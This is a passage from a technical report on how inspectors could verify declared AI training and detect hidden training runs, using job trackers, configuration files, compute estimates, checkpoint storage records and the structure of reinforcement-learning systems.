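*SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of the method in daily use on LUMI, a large supercomputer in Finland. The trial collected fuzzy hashes and library lists from 12 volunteers, who ran 13,448 jobs in about three months. One program's name and path didn't identify it, but its hashes matched those of a known copy of ICON, a climate model, with a score of 100 on all six points of comparison. The climate libraries it had loaded supported the match. Exact hashes aren't enough to identify software like ICON, since one user ran 175 different versions of it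 in 64 jobs.

The match was possible because ICON was already in the collection under its own name. A secret training program would have no labelled copy to match unless the operator had declared something similar. SIREN also has some of the same gaps as XALT. It uses LD_PRELOAD, so it misses statically linked programs, and it doesn't yet collect data inside containers.

### Catching cryptocurrency miners

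In nearly all of this research, the users had nothing to hide. The main exception is research on cryptocurrency mining, in which people earn money by having computers repeat a calculation an enormous number of times. Mining uses a lot of electricity and hardware, so it is attractive to anyone who can make a public institution pay for both. Jakobsche and Ciorba cite news reports of Dogecoin mining on Harvard's research computers and bitcoin mining on a US agency's machines in 2014, nuclear engineers caught mining on a Russian laboratory's supercomputer in 2018, and attackers who hijacked European supercomputers for mining in 2020.

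*Crypto-Hotwire* (2021) describes a university where investigations of cryptocurrency mining began with a warning from a partner institution or government agency, a machine behaving strangely, or network traffic to a mining pool, a server that coordinates many miners. Staff then confirmed the suspicion with software evidence by searching the machine for mining files, scheduled tasks and suspicious entries in the command history.

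Researchers have also tried to recognize mining from its effect on the hardware. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) built signatures of the main mining algorithms from a processor's performance counters ("HPC" here means hardware performance counters). Their experiments included every currency mined by the ten largest pools. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) proposed identifying activity on supercomputers from power use, partly because tracing a program's calls to the operating system can slow the program considerably.

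Cryptocurrency mining is probably much easier to detect than secret AI training. Miners run a small number of publicly known algorithms and usually have to contact a pool outside the institution. A training run can finish without any outside contact, and on an AI cluster it would share most of its code with permitted jobs. How well centers detect miners is also hard to judge, because the known cases are the ones where someone was caught.

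### When the center itself is the suspect

If a chemist mines bitcoin on a supercomputing center's machines, the center loses computing time and gets bad publicity. Its staff therefore have little reason to help users deceive them and a strong incentive to keep good records. This makes the centers a fairly good precedent for a cloud company checking its tenants, provided that customers agree to run a tracker on their rented machines.

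Under an agreement between states, the operator would install the tracker, and XALT gives the installer a lot of control over what it records. To keep the database manageable, each center decides which servers and file paths to track, and the usual settings ignore system directories such as /usr/bin. An operator could keep its training program out of the database by installing it in an ignored directory, without deleting or forging any entries. According to the XALT documentation, centers can also choose not to save the commands that users type. This protects users' privacy, but it would prevent an inspector from seeing details such as the name of a settings file.

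Inspectors could still use parts of this practice. A declaration could work like an allocation, with the operator stating each project's purpose, programs and budget of GPU-hours before it began. The inspector would then compare these with what ran. Having committed itself early, the operator couldn't later invent an explanation to fit the records. The inspector could also write the tracker's filter and require it to cover containers, Python packages and every task in a job.

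But the operator could remove the tracker from some servers, so the inspector would also need remote attestation of what each server had loaded.

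## What declared code and framework settings show

A tracker that records only "Python with PyTorch" doesn't show whether a job is training or inference, but a person can usually tell by reading the script. If an agreement required operators to declare their code, inspectors could look for a few lines that training needs but inference doesn't.

### Training code and serving code

The core of a simple PyTorch training program looks like this:

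```
for inputs, targets in data_loader:
    loss = loss_function(model(inputs), targets)
    loss.backward()
    optimizer.step()
    optimizer.zero_grad()
```

The data loader reads batches of examples from disk. The first line inside the loop runs the forward pass and calculates the loss, and the next two run the backward pass and the optimizer step. The last line clears the gradients before the next batch.

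A serving program has a different loop, which in simplified form is:

```
while True:
    batch = choose_requests(waiting_requests, kv_cache)
    new_tokens = model(batch, kv_cache)
    send_to_users(new_tokens)
```

Serving a model doesn't change its weights. Users' requests wait in a queue, and a batching policy determines which ones the GPU handles together. The key-value cache stores intermediate results for the text so far, so the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every new token.

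In real programs, these lines are among thousands of others, so the settings are often quicker to read than the code. The table compares settings from NVIDIA's *Training Examples* for Megatron, a framework for training large language models, with settings from the documentation for vLLM, a serving engine.

| Purpose | Megatron (training) | vLLM (serving) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of input | Path to a prepared dataset | Network address and port for requests |
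| Amount of work | Number of training steps | No limit; the server runs until someone stops it |
| Batching | Fixed number of sequences per step | Maximum tokens and sequences per pass |
| Order of work | Order of the training data | First come first served, or by priority |
| Changing weights | Learning rate, weight decay, gradient clipping | None |
| Memory | Batch size per GPU | Share of GPU memory to use, size and number format of the key-value cache |
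| Output | Checkpoint every 1,000 steps in the example | Replies to users; request logs only if the operator turns them on |
| Splitting the model across GPUs | Tensor and pipeline parallel sizes | Tensor and pipeline parallel sizes |

The most useful settings for an inspector are those that exist only for training or only for inference. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, a US supercomputing center, lists 17 optimizers that users of its Megatron software can choose from, and a server that only answers requests needs none of them. Parallel sizes don't distinguish the two, because engineers split large models across GPUs for both. Some reinforcement learning programs also contain both a training loop and an inference loop.

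### Calculating the size of a run

An inspector can also use a training configuration to estimate how many operations the run needed. One of NVIDIA's examples trains a model with 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096 (the number of values that represent each token inside the model). Each step processes 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and the run lasts 100,000 steps.

1. Tokens per step: $32 \times 2{,}048 = 65{,}536$.
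2. Total tokens: $D = 65{,}536 \times 100{,}000 \approx 6.55 \times 10^9$.
3. Parameters, another name for the weights: a standard layer with hidden size $h$ has about $12h^2$ of them, so $N \approx 12 \times 32 \times 4{,}096^2 \approx 6.44 \times 10^9$. This leaves out the table that converts tokens into numbers, whose size depends on the vocabulary.
4. Total operations: $C = 6ND \approx 2.5 \times 10^{20}$.

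The 6 counts the operations per weight per token in the forward and backward passes. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as much work, which adds four more operations.

The example uses eight GPUs. They would finish in about 22 hours, or 176 GPU-hours, if each performed the $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second assumed earlier for the sixty-day job. If the scheduler recorded 5.9 million GPU-hours for the job, the declared configuration would account for almost none of them.

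The training compute estimated from a declared configuration depends on only five entries: layers, hidden size, sequences per step, sequence length and number of steps. Doubling the hidden size quadruples the estimate, while doubling any of the others doubles it. The learning rate, file paths and number of GPUs have no effect. An operator could therefore make a huge run look small by lowering the number of steps in the declared copy.

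Other entries can still expose a false declaration. *Command Line Arguments*, the documentation for another training toolkit, ms-swift, defines the total batch as the batch per device, times the number of copies of the model, times the number of batches whose gradients are added up before each update. NVIDIA's example has four sequences per GPU and eight copies, which gives 32. With the same settings on 4,096 GPUs, the total would be at least 16,384, so a declared batch of 32 couldn't be right. An inspector should also check whether the entry for loading a checkpoint points to an earlier run, because the model may then have had far more training than the calculation shows.

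The formula is quite accurate for the models it suits. NVIDIA counts $2.20 \times 10^{15}$ operations to train the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 design on one 2,048-token sequence, and $6ND$ gives $2.15 \times 10^{15}$. The formula leaves out most of the work of comparing tokens with each other, which adds a fraction of roughly $s/12h$ for sequences of $s$ tokens. That is only 4% in the worked example, but at 131,072 tokens it would more than triple the total. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, $N$ should include only the weights in use. The GPUs do about $8ND$ operations if the program saves memory by repeating the whole forward pass during the backward pass, which is an option in ms-swift.

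The European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* recommend the same formula to developers who have to estimate their training compute. Developers can instead use GPU-hours, peak speed and average utilization, as in the sixty-day example. The guidelines apply only one of the two methods to each of eight unnamed models.

The two methods may give very different estimates. One of the eight models has 1 billion parameters and took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s, which is $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ operations under the guidelines' assumption of 50% utilization. For $6ND$ to give the same answer, the developer would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens, three times the largest figure given for any other model on the list. An inspector would need both estimates to notice this discrepancy. The GPUs may have run far below 50% utilization,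 or the hours may include other work.

### Installed software and executed software

A list of the software on a server is weak evidence of what the server does. Operators often give every machine the same container, so the training library Megatron may be on the disk of a server that has only answered requests. A record that a program called the backward pass and the optimizer on 512 servers for sixty days would be much stronger evidence of training.

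Even executed code can be misleading. NVIDIA's simplest Megatron example runs a real training loop on mock data to check that the software works. An operator could declare a run like this as cover or use it to fill time. A job that starts with the command `vllm serve` could also run a training loop that its operator wrote, because vLLM lets an operator replace the class that runs the model or the one that schedules requests, or load Python code that comes with a downloaded model.

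Reading the Python may not be enough either. Engineers write custom kernels to make models faster, and the Python then contains only a call to a compiled file. A kernel called "fast_attention" could also calculate gradients and update weights, and the Python would contain no reference to a backward pass or an optimizer. The inspector would need the kernel's source code and some way to confirm that the compiled file was built from it.

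Compilers make the code harder to follow even when nobody is hiding anything. They can merge many operations into a few kernels, and a CUDA graph records a sequence of kernels so that the GPU can replay it as a unit. vLLM uses CUDA graphs by default. An operator can turn them off with the `enforce-eager` setting, which would make the program easier to compare with its source but probably slower.

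Programs are hardest to judge when their behavior depends on their input. Baker and colleagues give the example of "training" code that finds finished weights encoded in its data and copies them into the model. Another program might switch to a safer model whenever it receives a question about safety. An inspector could run either program on ordinary examples and see nothing wrong.

Inspectors could also use a short period of access to the code to improve other checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that they read the code in one data center, label the power and network measurements there, and train a classifier to use in other data centers. The paper warns that a state might evade the classifier by slowing its training until it resembled inference. This could double the time or the number of chips needed, which a determined state might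 accept.

### Checking declared code and data

Baker and colleagues use the term "data and code validation" to mean checking that declared programs and datasets have the expected properties and no malicious features. They suggest three ways to check code: requiring a fixed structure, proving mathematically how the code behaves, and having an AI model review it. Mathematical proof would be the most rigorous, but it can slow engineers down and severely restrict how they write programs.

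The fixed structure is that of gradient descent. For weights $W_i$ and a batch of data $X_i$, training code would have to fit these two equations:

$$g_i = \nabla_W L(f_{W_i}(X_i)), \qquad W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, \dots, g_i)$$

Here $f$ is the forward pass, $L$ is the loss and $g_i$ is the gradient. The update rule $u$ uses only the current and earlier gradients, which is enough for common optimizers such as Adam. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping $u$ simple, for example by limiting it to 10,000 characters of Python.

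The operator would supply the forward pass, backward pass and update rule as separate functions. The inspector would run each function in a sandbox that lets it access only its permitted inputs, and pass the results from one to the next. The inspector could also replace the operator's backward pass with a trusted one to check that the gradients are correct. Code split up this way may be slow, so the operator might also have to submit a fast version, and the inspector would check that the two versions' outputs were similar enough.

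These rules would stop a program from simply copying finished weights into a model, but they leave a lot of freedom in the forward pass and the loss. Baker and colleagues mention a hypothetical loss that pulls the model toward a target. In a crude version, the forward pass returns the weights themselves and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W - T \rVert^2$, where $T$ is a finished model hidden in the data. The gradient is $W - T$. With a learning rate of 1, the update gives

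$$W_{i+1} = W_i - (W_i - T) = T$$

The program has installed the finished model in one step, and every gradient is mathematically correct.

This version should be easy to catch in a large model because the data has to contain $T$. In the worked example, the weights are about 13 gigabytes at two bytes each, while one step's tokens are about 130 kilobytes. A program that moved the weights gradually, using a smaller hidden message, would be harder to rule out. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether the gradients are suspiciously similar to each other and whether the model has memorized its most recent data, as models normally do.

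The proposed checks on the data are comparing its token frequencies with those of ordinary text, tracing a random sample to its source, and measuring how well an existing model predicts it. None of these is foolproof, because someone could plant a message in a public dataset years before using it, and unusual data may come from an honest experiment.

No one has yet shown that such checks reliably catch code written to deceive. Baker and colleagues list tests for this as an open research problem and say that validation can only strengthen other methods. They expect padding to be especially hard to detect. Padding means declared calculations that have no real effect and that the cluster may never have run. An operator could use it to account for GPU-hours spent on secret training.

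Inspectors would have some advantages over other people who look for hidden features in software. They need to know only how the code behaves on the declared inputs, not on every possible input. They could also store the code and check it again years later with better tools, which might deter an operator who could fool today's tests. An operator may be willing to show the code openly for work such as a climate simulation. These advantages all assume that the cluster ran the declared code, which an inspector can test by repeating parts of the run.

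### Bills of materials for AI models

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, and some companies and researchers now want similar lists for AI models. The main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, both have fields for AI. But developers often fill in these lists by hand, so a list may be no more reliable than any other declaration.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a training platform that generates the list itself. An engineer uploads a model, a dataset and the training settings but can't run any other code on the machine. The platform trains the model inside a container, records the software environment, calculates a SHA-256 hash of each input and output, and signs the list with its private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and can hash a dataset or model to check that it matches the one on the list.

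This added about 0.4 seconds to each job in tests, whether training took 13 seconds or 231. But the tests used one computer with a consumer GPU and varied only the number of passes through the data. Hashing time grows with file size, so hashing a large language model and its dataset would take longer, though probably still only a tiny fraction of the time of a sixty-day run.

The more serious limitation is that the platform supports only a few approved TensorFlow workflows for classifying things or predicting numbers, because engineers who could run their own code might falsify the record. Frontier developers rely heavily on custom code, so they couldn't use the platform in its present form. Vandendriessche and colleagues point out that even a model file saved with Keras, a popular AI library, can include a layer that runs arbitrary commands when someone opens the file. Their platform uses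 Keras's safe loading mode, but they acknowledge that this may not block every attack.

The signature is also only as trustworthy as whoever runs the platform. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a consumer protection agency could back it, which might work for companies within one country. But under an agreement between states, an operator that controls the signing key could sign a false list. It could also train a model on other machines without producing a list.

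### What EU law requires developers to document

The EU's AI Act already requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe to keep technical documentation, including the numbers used to calculate $6ND$. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives $10^{23}$ training operations as a rough guide to which models count as general-purpose, provided they can generate language, images or video.

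Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. The EU's AI Office can request more precise figures than national authorities can.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Two significant figures | A range, such as 50 to 100 billion |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure |
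| Training time | Calendar days and chip-days, to one significant figure | A range, such as 1 to 3 months |
| Training operations | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude |
| Energy used in training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures |

The AI Office could check these figures against each other. The form's sample values, which show the number format, include 73 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens and $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations. They aren't meant to describe one model, but if a company submitted them together, $6ND$ would account for only about $6.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The company might explain that it used the rest to generate synthetic training data. The Commission's guidelines count those operations in the total even if the developer discards some of the data.

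The form has no fields for job logs or configuration files, and the Commission recommends about 400 words for the description of the training process. The Commission can request further information and evaluate the model itself. According to its guidelines, it gained the power to impose fines on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

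These rules weren't designed to reveal hidden training. The guidelines allow estimates to be off by up to 30%. For a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations, that is $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, thirty times the guide figure for a general-purpose model. Developers also don't have to count evaluations, failed experiments with synthetic data, or the training of separate models that score outputs. Each form covers one model, so adding up all of a company's forms wouldn't give the total for any of its clusters.

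## What checkpoints and storage traffic show

A declared training configuration normally specifies how often the program should save a checkpoint. An inspector can compare that setting with the storage system's record of the files the program wrote.

Long training runs save checkpoints mainly because hardware fails. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model (405 billion parameters) on up to 16,384 GPUs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the job stopped 466 times in one 54-day period, or about every 2.8 hours. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (Gossman, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) mentions other reasons to save, such as making way for a more urgent job or going back to a point before training became unstable.

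A serving job has much less to save, because the replacement for a crashed server can read the same weights. If each of the 6,000 pods in Record B loaded a 140 GB model from shared storage, they would read 840 TB over the sixty days without writing any weights back.

### Why a checkpoint is larger than the model

A program needs more than the weights to resume a training run exactly. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the checkpointing system that the Chinese company ByteDance uses. The system's checkpoints contain the weights, optimizer state, step number, learning-rate schedule, position in the training data and random number generator state.

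The optimizer state takes up most of the space. In mixed-precision training, GPUs do most of the arithmetic with 2-byte weights, but the program applies each update to a 4-byte master copy, because rounding would wipe out many small changes to the 2-byte version. Adam's two running averages are the first moment (of the gradient) and the second moment (of its square), and each usually takes 4 bytes per weight. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the total is:

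| Contents | Bytes per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the form used for serving | 2 | 140 GB |
| Master copy of the weights | 4 | 280 GB |
| First moment | 4 | 280 GB |
| Second moment | 4 | 280 GB |
| Resumable checkpoint | 14 | 980 GB |

The resumable checkpoint is seven times the size of the serving copy for any model trained this way. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, also gives 980 GB for the resumable checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model. MLCommons, the industry group behind the MLPerf benchmarks, tests storage for a trillion-parameter model with a 15 TB checkpoint, of which 13.2 TB is optimizer state. If a cluster keeps writing sets of files seven times the size of the model its operator claims to serve, the inspector has good reason to suspect training.

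### Checkpoints in storage records

Some of the most detailed measurements come from an SK Telecom cluster where the company Upstage trained the 102-billion-parameter model Solar Open in 2025. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 55 days of this work, mostly on 480 GPUs. The company's engineers searched for moments when the servers together wrote more than 20 GB per second to shared storage, and found 523 checkpoints of about 1.3 TB each. In the main stage of pretraining, the median interval between checkpoints was 2.23 hours, with a standard deviation of only 5.4 minutes. GPU utilization dipped during each save and was otherwise above 99%.

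The intervals also reflected changes in the training. When Upstage lengthened the training sequences from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, each step took longer and the interval grew to 3.32 hours.

Reads would have been much less informative. After a restart, the servers read checkpoints and training data for about 25 minutes, at up to about 230 GB per second. They then read almost nothing, because the data stayed in their memory. An inspector who looked only at reads could have mistaken them for servers that had just loaded a model.

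A storage supplier can recognize training without access to the GPUs. Lockwood (2025), in *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, analyzed more than 85,000 checkpoints from 40 runs that stored their data on systems from VAST Data, Lockwood's employer. Each run used more than 1,024 GPUs. Lockwood grouped the checkpoints into runs with a clustering method, then divided the typical checkpoint size in each group by 14 bytes per parameter to estimate the model's parameter count, with an uncertainty of about ±15%. The same calculation for Solar Open gives 92.5 billion parameters, 9% below the true number. This is accurate for such a simple method, but none of the customers had a reason to disguise their files.

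| Run | Checkpoint size | Interval | Time to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open, main pretraining (Lablup) | 1.3 TB | 2.23 hours | About 18 seconds |
| Solar Open, longest sequences (Lablup) | 1.3 TB | 1.36 hours | About 30 seconds |
| 800-billion-parameter model (Lockwood) | About 11 TB | 40 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Trillion-parameter model on 100,000 accelerators, calculated (MLCommons) | 15 TB | 1.5 minutes | At most 4.4 seconds |

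The last row is calculated rather than measured. MLCommons assumes about 20 checkpoints between failures, which would mean one every 9.3 minutes on a cluster of 16,000 accelerators. The intervals in the storage records are much longer, probably because many programs save checkpoints frequently to disks inside each server and copy only some of them to shared storage. Lockwood cites Meta's finding that only about 5% of failures involved the loss of a whole server, so the local copy usually survives.

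Engineers often estimate the best interval with the Young/Daly formula:

$$T = \sqrt{2\delta M}$$

Here $\delta$ is the time it takes to save a checkpoint and $M$ is the average time between interruptions. For the sixty-day job on 4,096 GPUs, with a failure every seven hours and 30 seconds per save, the formula gives an interval of about 20 minutes, or roughly 4,300 checkpoints in all. A different number isn't proof of cheating, since Solar Open's interval in main pretraining was three times what the formula recommends.

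Faster storage makes checkpoint writes harder to see. The Aurora supercomputer at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) wrote a full checkpoint of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in under ten seconds, according to ALCF's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI*. In the September 2026 round of MLPerf tests, one system wrote a checkpoint of a 1.25-trillion-parameter model in 17.7 seconds (StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0*). An inspector who samples the write speed once a minute could miss these writes, but a running total of bytes written would still include them.

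### Training only an adapter

The signal is far weaker when a developer fine-tunes a model with a low-rank adapter. This method leaves each original $d \times k$ weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ ($d \times r$) and $A$ ($r \times k$), so the layer uses $W + BA$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which together have $r(d+k)$ parameters, compared with the $dk$ in $W$.

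With $d = k = 8{,}192$ and $r = 16$, the adapter has 262,144 parameters, or 0.39% of the original matrix's 67 million. At that proportion, a 70-billion-parameter model would have about 273 million trainable parameters. A resumable checkpoint of the adapter would take up 3.8 GB instead of 980 GB, and the finished adapter would take up about half a gigabyte.

Lablup's search would have missed this. Its readings were 30 seconds apart, and 3.8 GB spread over 30 seconds is 0.13 GB per second, far below the threshold of 20 GB per second. The GPUs still have to run forward and backward passes through the whole model, so the job's GPU-hours and power use don't shrink in the same proportion. This gap may not matter for an agreement that limits only large pretraining runs, but it would matter for one that also restricts fine-tuning.

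Developers can also shrink checkpoints when they train all the weights. *LayerCheck* (2026) describes a system for post-training (the stages after pretraining) that saves a layer only once it has changed significantly. The system cut the total size of a run's checkpoints by a factor of up to 22.6.

### What a series of checkpoints adds

A single checkpoint shows that a model exists, but not how or where it was trained. A series of checkpoints is better evidence of training if the weights differ from one file to the next, because ordinary serving doesn't change them.

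An operator could fake differences between checkpoints by adding random noise to a finished model and saving the results. To test for this, the inspector could run each checkpoint on the same sample of text and check that the loss falls as it normally does in training. The inspector could also check the size of the changes. One Adam step usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate, so at Llama 3's peak rate of $8 \times 10^{-5}$, a weight should move by at most about 0.008 in 100 steps. A much larger jump would suggest that someone had swapped in weights from another model. An operator faking checkpoints would also have to invent optimizer states that fit the changes in the weights.

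The step numbers help account for how the compute was used. Suppose the sixty-day job trains a 70-billion-parameter model with 16 million tokens per step. At the speed assumed earlier, the GPUs can process about 3.9 million tokens per second, so checkpoints 20 minutes apart should be nearly 300 steps apart. If they are only 150 steps apart, either the program ran inefficiently or about half of the computing went to something else.

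*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a "training transcript" that contains the training data, the training settings and snapshots of the weights. An inspector would check that the initial weights look random, which helps rule out training that secretly started from an earlier model. The inspector would then choose pairs of neighboring snapshots, repeat the training from the first to the second in each pair, and compare the result with the second snapshot.

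### Training that leaves few checkpoints

Newer systems often recover from failures without reading shared storage. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes ByteRobust, which keeps checkpoint copies in the memory of the same server and of other servers. *TierCheck* (2026) describes a similar system that frequently saves only the changes since the last full copy and uses remote storage as a last resort. In reinforcement learning, a training program can also send new weights to inference servers over the network.

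AWS reports in *Introducing checkpointless and elastic training on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* that Amazon trained its latest Nova models on tens of thousands of accelerators with a method that restores a failed machine's state from healthy machines instead of from a checkpoint. *All is Not Lost* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) describes an experimental method that doesn't need an exact copy, because it replaces a lost group of layers with a weighted average of the groups on either side.

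These methods remove one reason to save checkpoints, but developers have others. Wan and colleagues counted how often jobs on ByteDance's platform loaded a checkpoint onto a different arrangement of GPUs over six months. Jobs did this 1,870 times to resume pretraining, 13,080 times to move to another stage of training and 19,844 times to evaluate the model. However, evaluation needs only the weights, so an operator who wanted to hide training could save 140 GB files for evaluation and never write the optimizer state to disk.

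Operators may delete checkpoints after saving them to disk. The 523 Solar Open checkpoints come to about 677 TB, but storage use on the cluster grew by only 510 TB. Unless the storage system compressed the files, someone probably deleted about a quarter of the checkpoint data. The remaining checkpoints can also be hard to inspect. Gossman and colleagues explain that some training frameworks split each checkpoint into hundreds or thousands of files, so an inspector needs all of them, and the index that connects them, to reconstruct the model.

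### Large writes from other work

Simulations save checkpoints for the same reason as training runs. *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* (2025) describes a simulation of the universe on 9,000 servers of the Frontier supercomputer. It wrote a checkpoint of 150 to 180 TB after each of 625 steps, or about every 19 minutes, and deleted old ones automatically. This is 4 to 5 GB per GPU, close to the top of the 1 MB to 4 GB range that Meta gives for Llama 3. A simulation and a training run could easily look alike if a storage log were the only evidence. The total checkpoint size might help distinguish them, because every GPU in the simulation holds different data, while a large training run usually has many copies of the model and needs to save only one.

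Serving can involve heavy writing too. Many servers now move their key-value caches to solid-state drives when GPU memory fills up, which *HBF Sucks?* (2026) describes as standard practice. According to *Gandalf* (2026), these writes can wear out a drive in months instead of years. In three of the four workloads in *Characterizing Predictability—Throughput Trade-offs of KV-Cache SSD Offloading in LMCache* (2026), the server wrote 2 to 5 GB of cache data, about as much as one adapter checkpoint. With the older of the two software versions tested, the server read almost nothing from the drive because the operating system had kept the data in memory.

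So an inspector can't distinguish inference from training just by whether a job reads or writes. A better sign of a large training run is many servers writing at the same moment, with the same total amount of data each time. Cache writes during inference should instead follow users' requests. Backups can also be large and regular, but they copy existing files, which an inspector could confirm by comparing hashes.

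### A rule for keeping checkpoints

ByteDance keeps all its checkpoint files "for traceability" and moves older ones to cheaper hard disks. An agreement couldn't rely on every operator to do this voluntarily. If the sixty-day job saved a 980 GB checkpoint every 20 minutes, keeping them all would take about 4.2 petabytes. That is less than 2% of the storage Meta had for Llama 3, but nearly twice the storage of the cluster that trained Solar Open.

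A cheaper rule could work as follows:

1. The operator writes a complete checkpoint to shared storage at a declared interval, even if the program normally recovers from memory. For an adapter, the operator also keeps the original model.
2. The operator immediately gives the inspector a hash of each checkpoint, so that nobody can alter it later without detection.
3. The operator keeps every checkpoint for a week, which takes about 500 TB.
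4. The inspector randomly selects one pair of consecutive checkpoints for each day. The operator keeps these until the inspector has finished all checks, and may delete the rest.

The selected pairs would need about 118 TB of storage for the whole run. Consecutive checkpoints matter because repeating 20 minutes of the job takes about 1,400 GPU-hours, while repeating a full day would take 98,000. The operator would also have to keep the files in their original form, because rearranging a checkpoint for a different number of GPUs changes the hashes.

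This rule covers only training that the operator declares. To look for training declared as something else, inspectors would need storage records for every job. Such records take up little space. Lablup's 55 days of readings from 63 servers, including GPU and network data, took up 126 GB. At the same rate, records for the sixty-day job would take up about 1.1 TB, little more than one checkpoint. But inspectors could still miss the training if the operator recovered from failures using copies held in memory and saved only the finished weights to storage, in a single write of 140 GB.

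## Reinforcement learning, where training and serving run together

Reinforcement learning, unlike pretraining, needs a serving engine, because the model learns from its own attempts at tasks and the cluster must run the model to produce them. A job log with separate labels for training and inference doesn't describe such a run well.

### One step of reinforcement learning

*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which the company Prime Intellect trained a 106-billion-parameter model on 60 servers with eight H200 GPUs each. One step went roughly as follows.

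1. The orchestrator, a small program that needs no GPU, sent each of 256 tasks to a pool of vLLM servers 16 times. The servers generated 4,096 attempts, called rollouts.
2. A scorer graded each rollout. For a math problem, a program compared the final answer with the correct one, and a second language model rechecked answers marked wrong. For a programming problem, the scorer ran up to 15 tests in a sandbox.
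3. The software compared each score with the average for the same task, $A_i = S_i - \bar{S}$, where $S_i$ is the score of rollout $i$. If all 16 attempts got the same score, every $A_i$ was zero and there was nothing to learn, so a filter discarded them.
4. The trainer, built on PyTorch's FSDP library, ran forward and backward passes over the rollouts and then an optimizer step. This made the tokens in above-average rollouts more likely and those in below-average rollouts less likely.
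5. The orchestrator passed the new weights to the vLLM servers. They paused to load the weights and then continued, often in the middle of an answer.

Each step took about 25 minutes. Only the fourth stage calculated gradients.

Other systems follow the same cycle with different software. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) uses vLLM to generate, DeepSpeed to train and the Redis database to pass rollouts between them. *Miles v0.1* (RadixArk, 2026) combines SGLang, another serving engine, with Megatron or FSDP. Older systems often had more models to run. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a common method that needs four: the model being trained, a fixed copy of it for comparison, a reward model that scores answers, and a critic that predicts the scores. The fixed copy and the reward model run only forward passes, so their work could truthfully be logged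 as inference.

### Sharing GPUs or separating them

In the simplest arrangement, generation and training take turns on the same GPUs. verl, the open-source version of HybridFlow, can work this way. *CTRL* (Yang, Li and Wen, 2026) measured a small verl run on four GPUs that spent 56% of each step generating, 39% training and 5% switching between the two. The scheduler would record one job whose size and failures looked like those of any other training run, but a list of the software the job executed would include both a serving engine and an optimizer.

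Alternating between generation and training wastes time because each batch has to wait for its longest answer. Many newer systems therefore give the two stages separate GPUs and run both continuously. The serving engines generate with slightly old weights while the trainer prepares the next version. Piché and colleagues found that this made learning about twice as fast on 128 H100s. AReaL, which researchers at Ant Group help develop, also overlaps the two stages. Its successor, AReaL-2.0, runs the agents, inference, training and weight transfers as separate services, according to *AReaL-DTE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Sheng and colleagues report that in 2024 OpenRLHF already placed each model on its own GPUs and kept one copy of the weights for training and another for generation.

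Separation can make the generation pool look much like a commercial service. The INTELLECT-3 pool consisted of standard vLLM servers with the same interface that many chat applications use. Each server ran independently because performance stopped improving when vLLM coordinated many of them. A fault in one server therefore needn't stop the rest, and that same pattern made Record B look like serving.

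The pools don't have to be in the same building either. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on a trusted cluster, using rollouts from volunteers' machines around the world. A cloud company that rented GPUs to one of these volunteers would have seen only a program running a language model. Prime Intellect kept a ledger of each volunteer's contribution, but an operator hiding a run wouldn't share one.

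Two systems from 2026 mix training and serving even more closely. One, *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), generates rollouts on GPUs that are also serving customers. When the researchers replayed a day of real requests on eight GPUs, serving used an average of 18.9% of the computing capacity, which left plenty for rollouts. Customers' requests take priority, so a log could correctly describe the GPUs as serving and still leave out the reinforcement learning. The researchers tested *ROSE* on up to 64 serving GPUs but don't describe using it in a commercial service.

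CTRL, a research prototype, runs a trainer and a serving engine on every GPU at the same time. Generation mostly waits for data from memory, while training mostly does arithmetic, so sharing a GPU slows each of them less than one might expect. An inspector couldn't divide this job into training and inference by GPU or by time of day.

| Arrangement | What the job log shows | How new weights reach the engine |
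|---|---|---|
| Taking turns on shared GPUs | One job with both kinds of software | Within the same servers |
| Separate pools in one cluster | One job, or a training job and a group of servers | Over the network or through shared storage |
| Pools at different sites | Only serving at some sites | Over the internet or a link between data centers |
| Rollouts on customer-serving GPUs | An ordinary serving deployment, plus a training job elsewhere | Over a link between clusters |
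| Both at once on every GPU | One job, with two programs on each GPU | Within the same servers |

### How much of the work is generation

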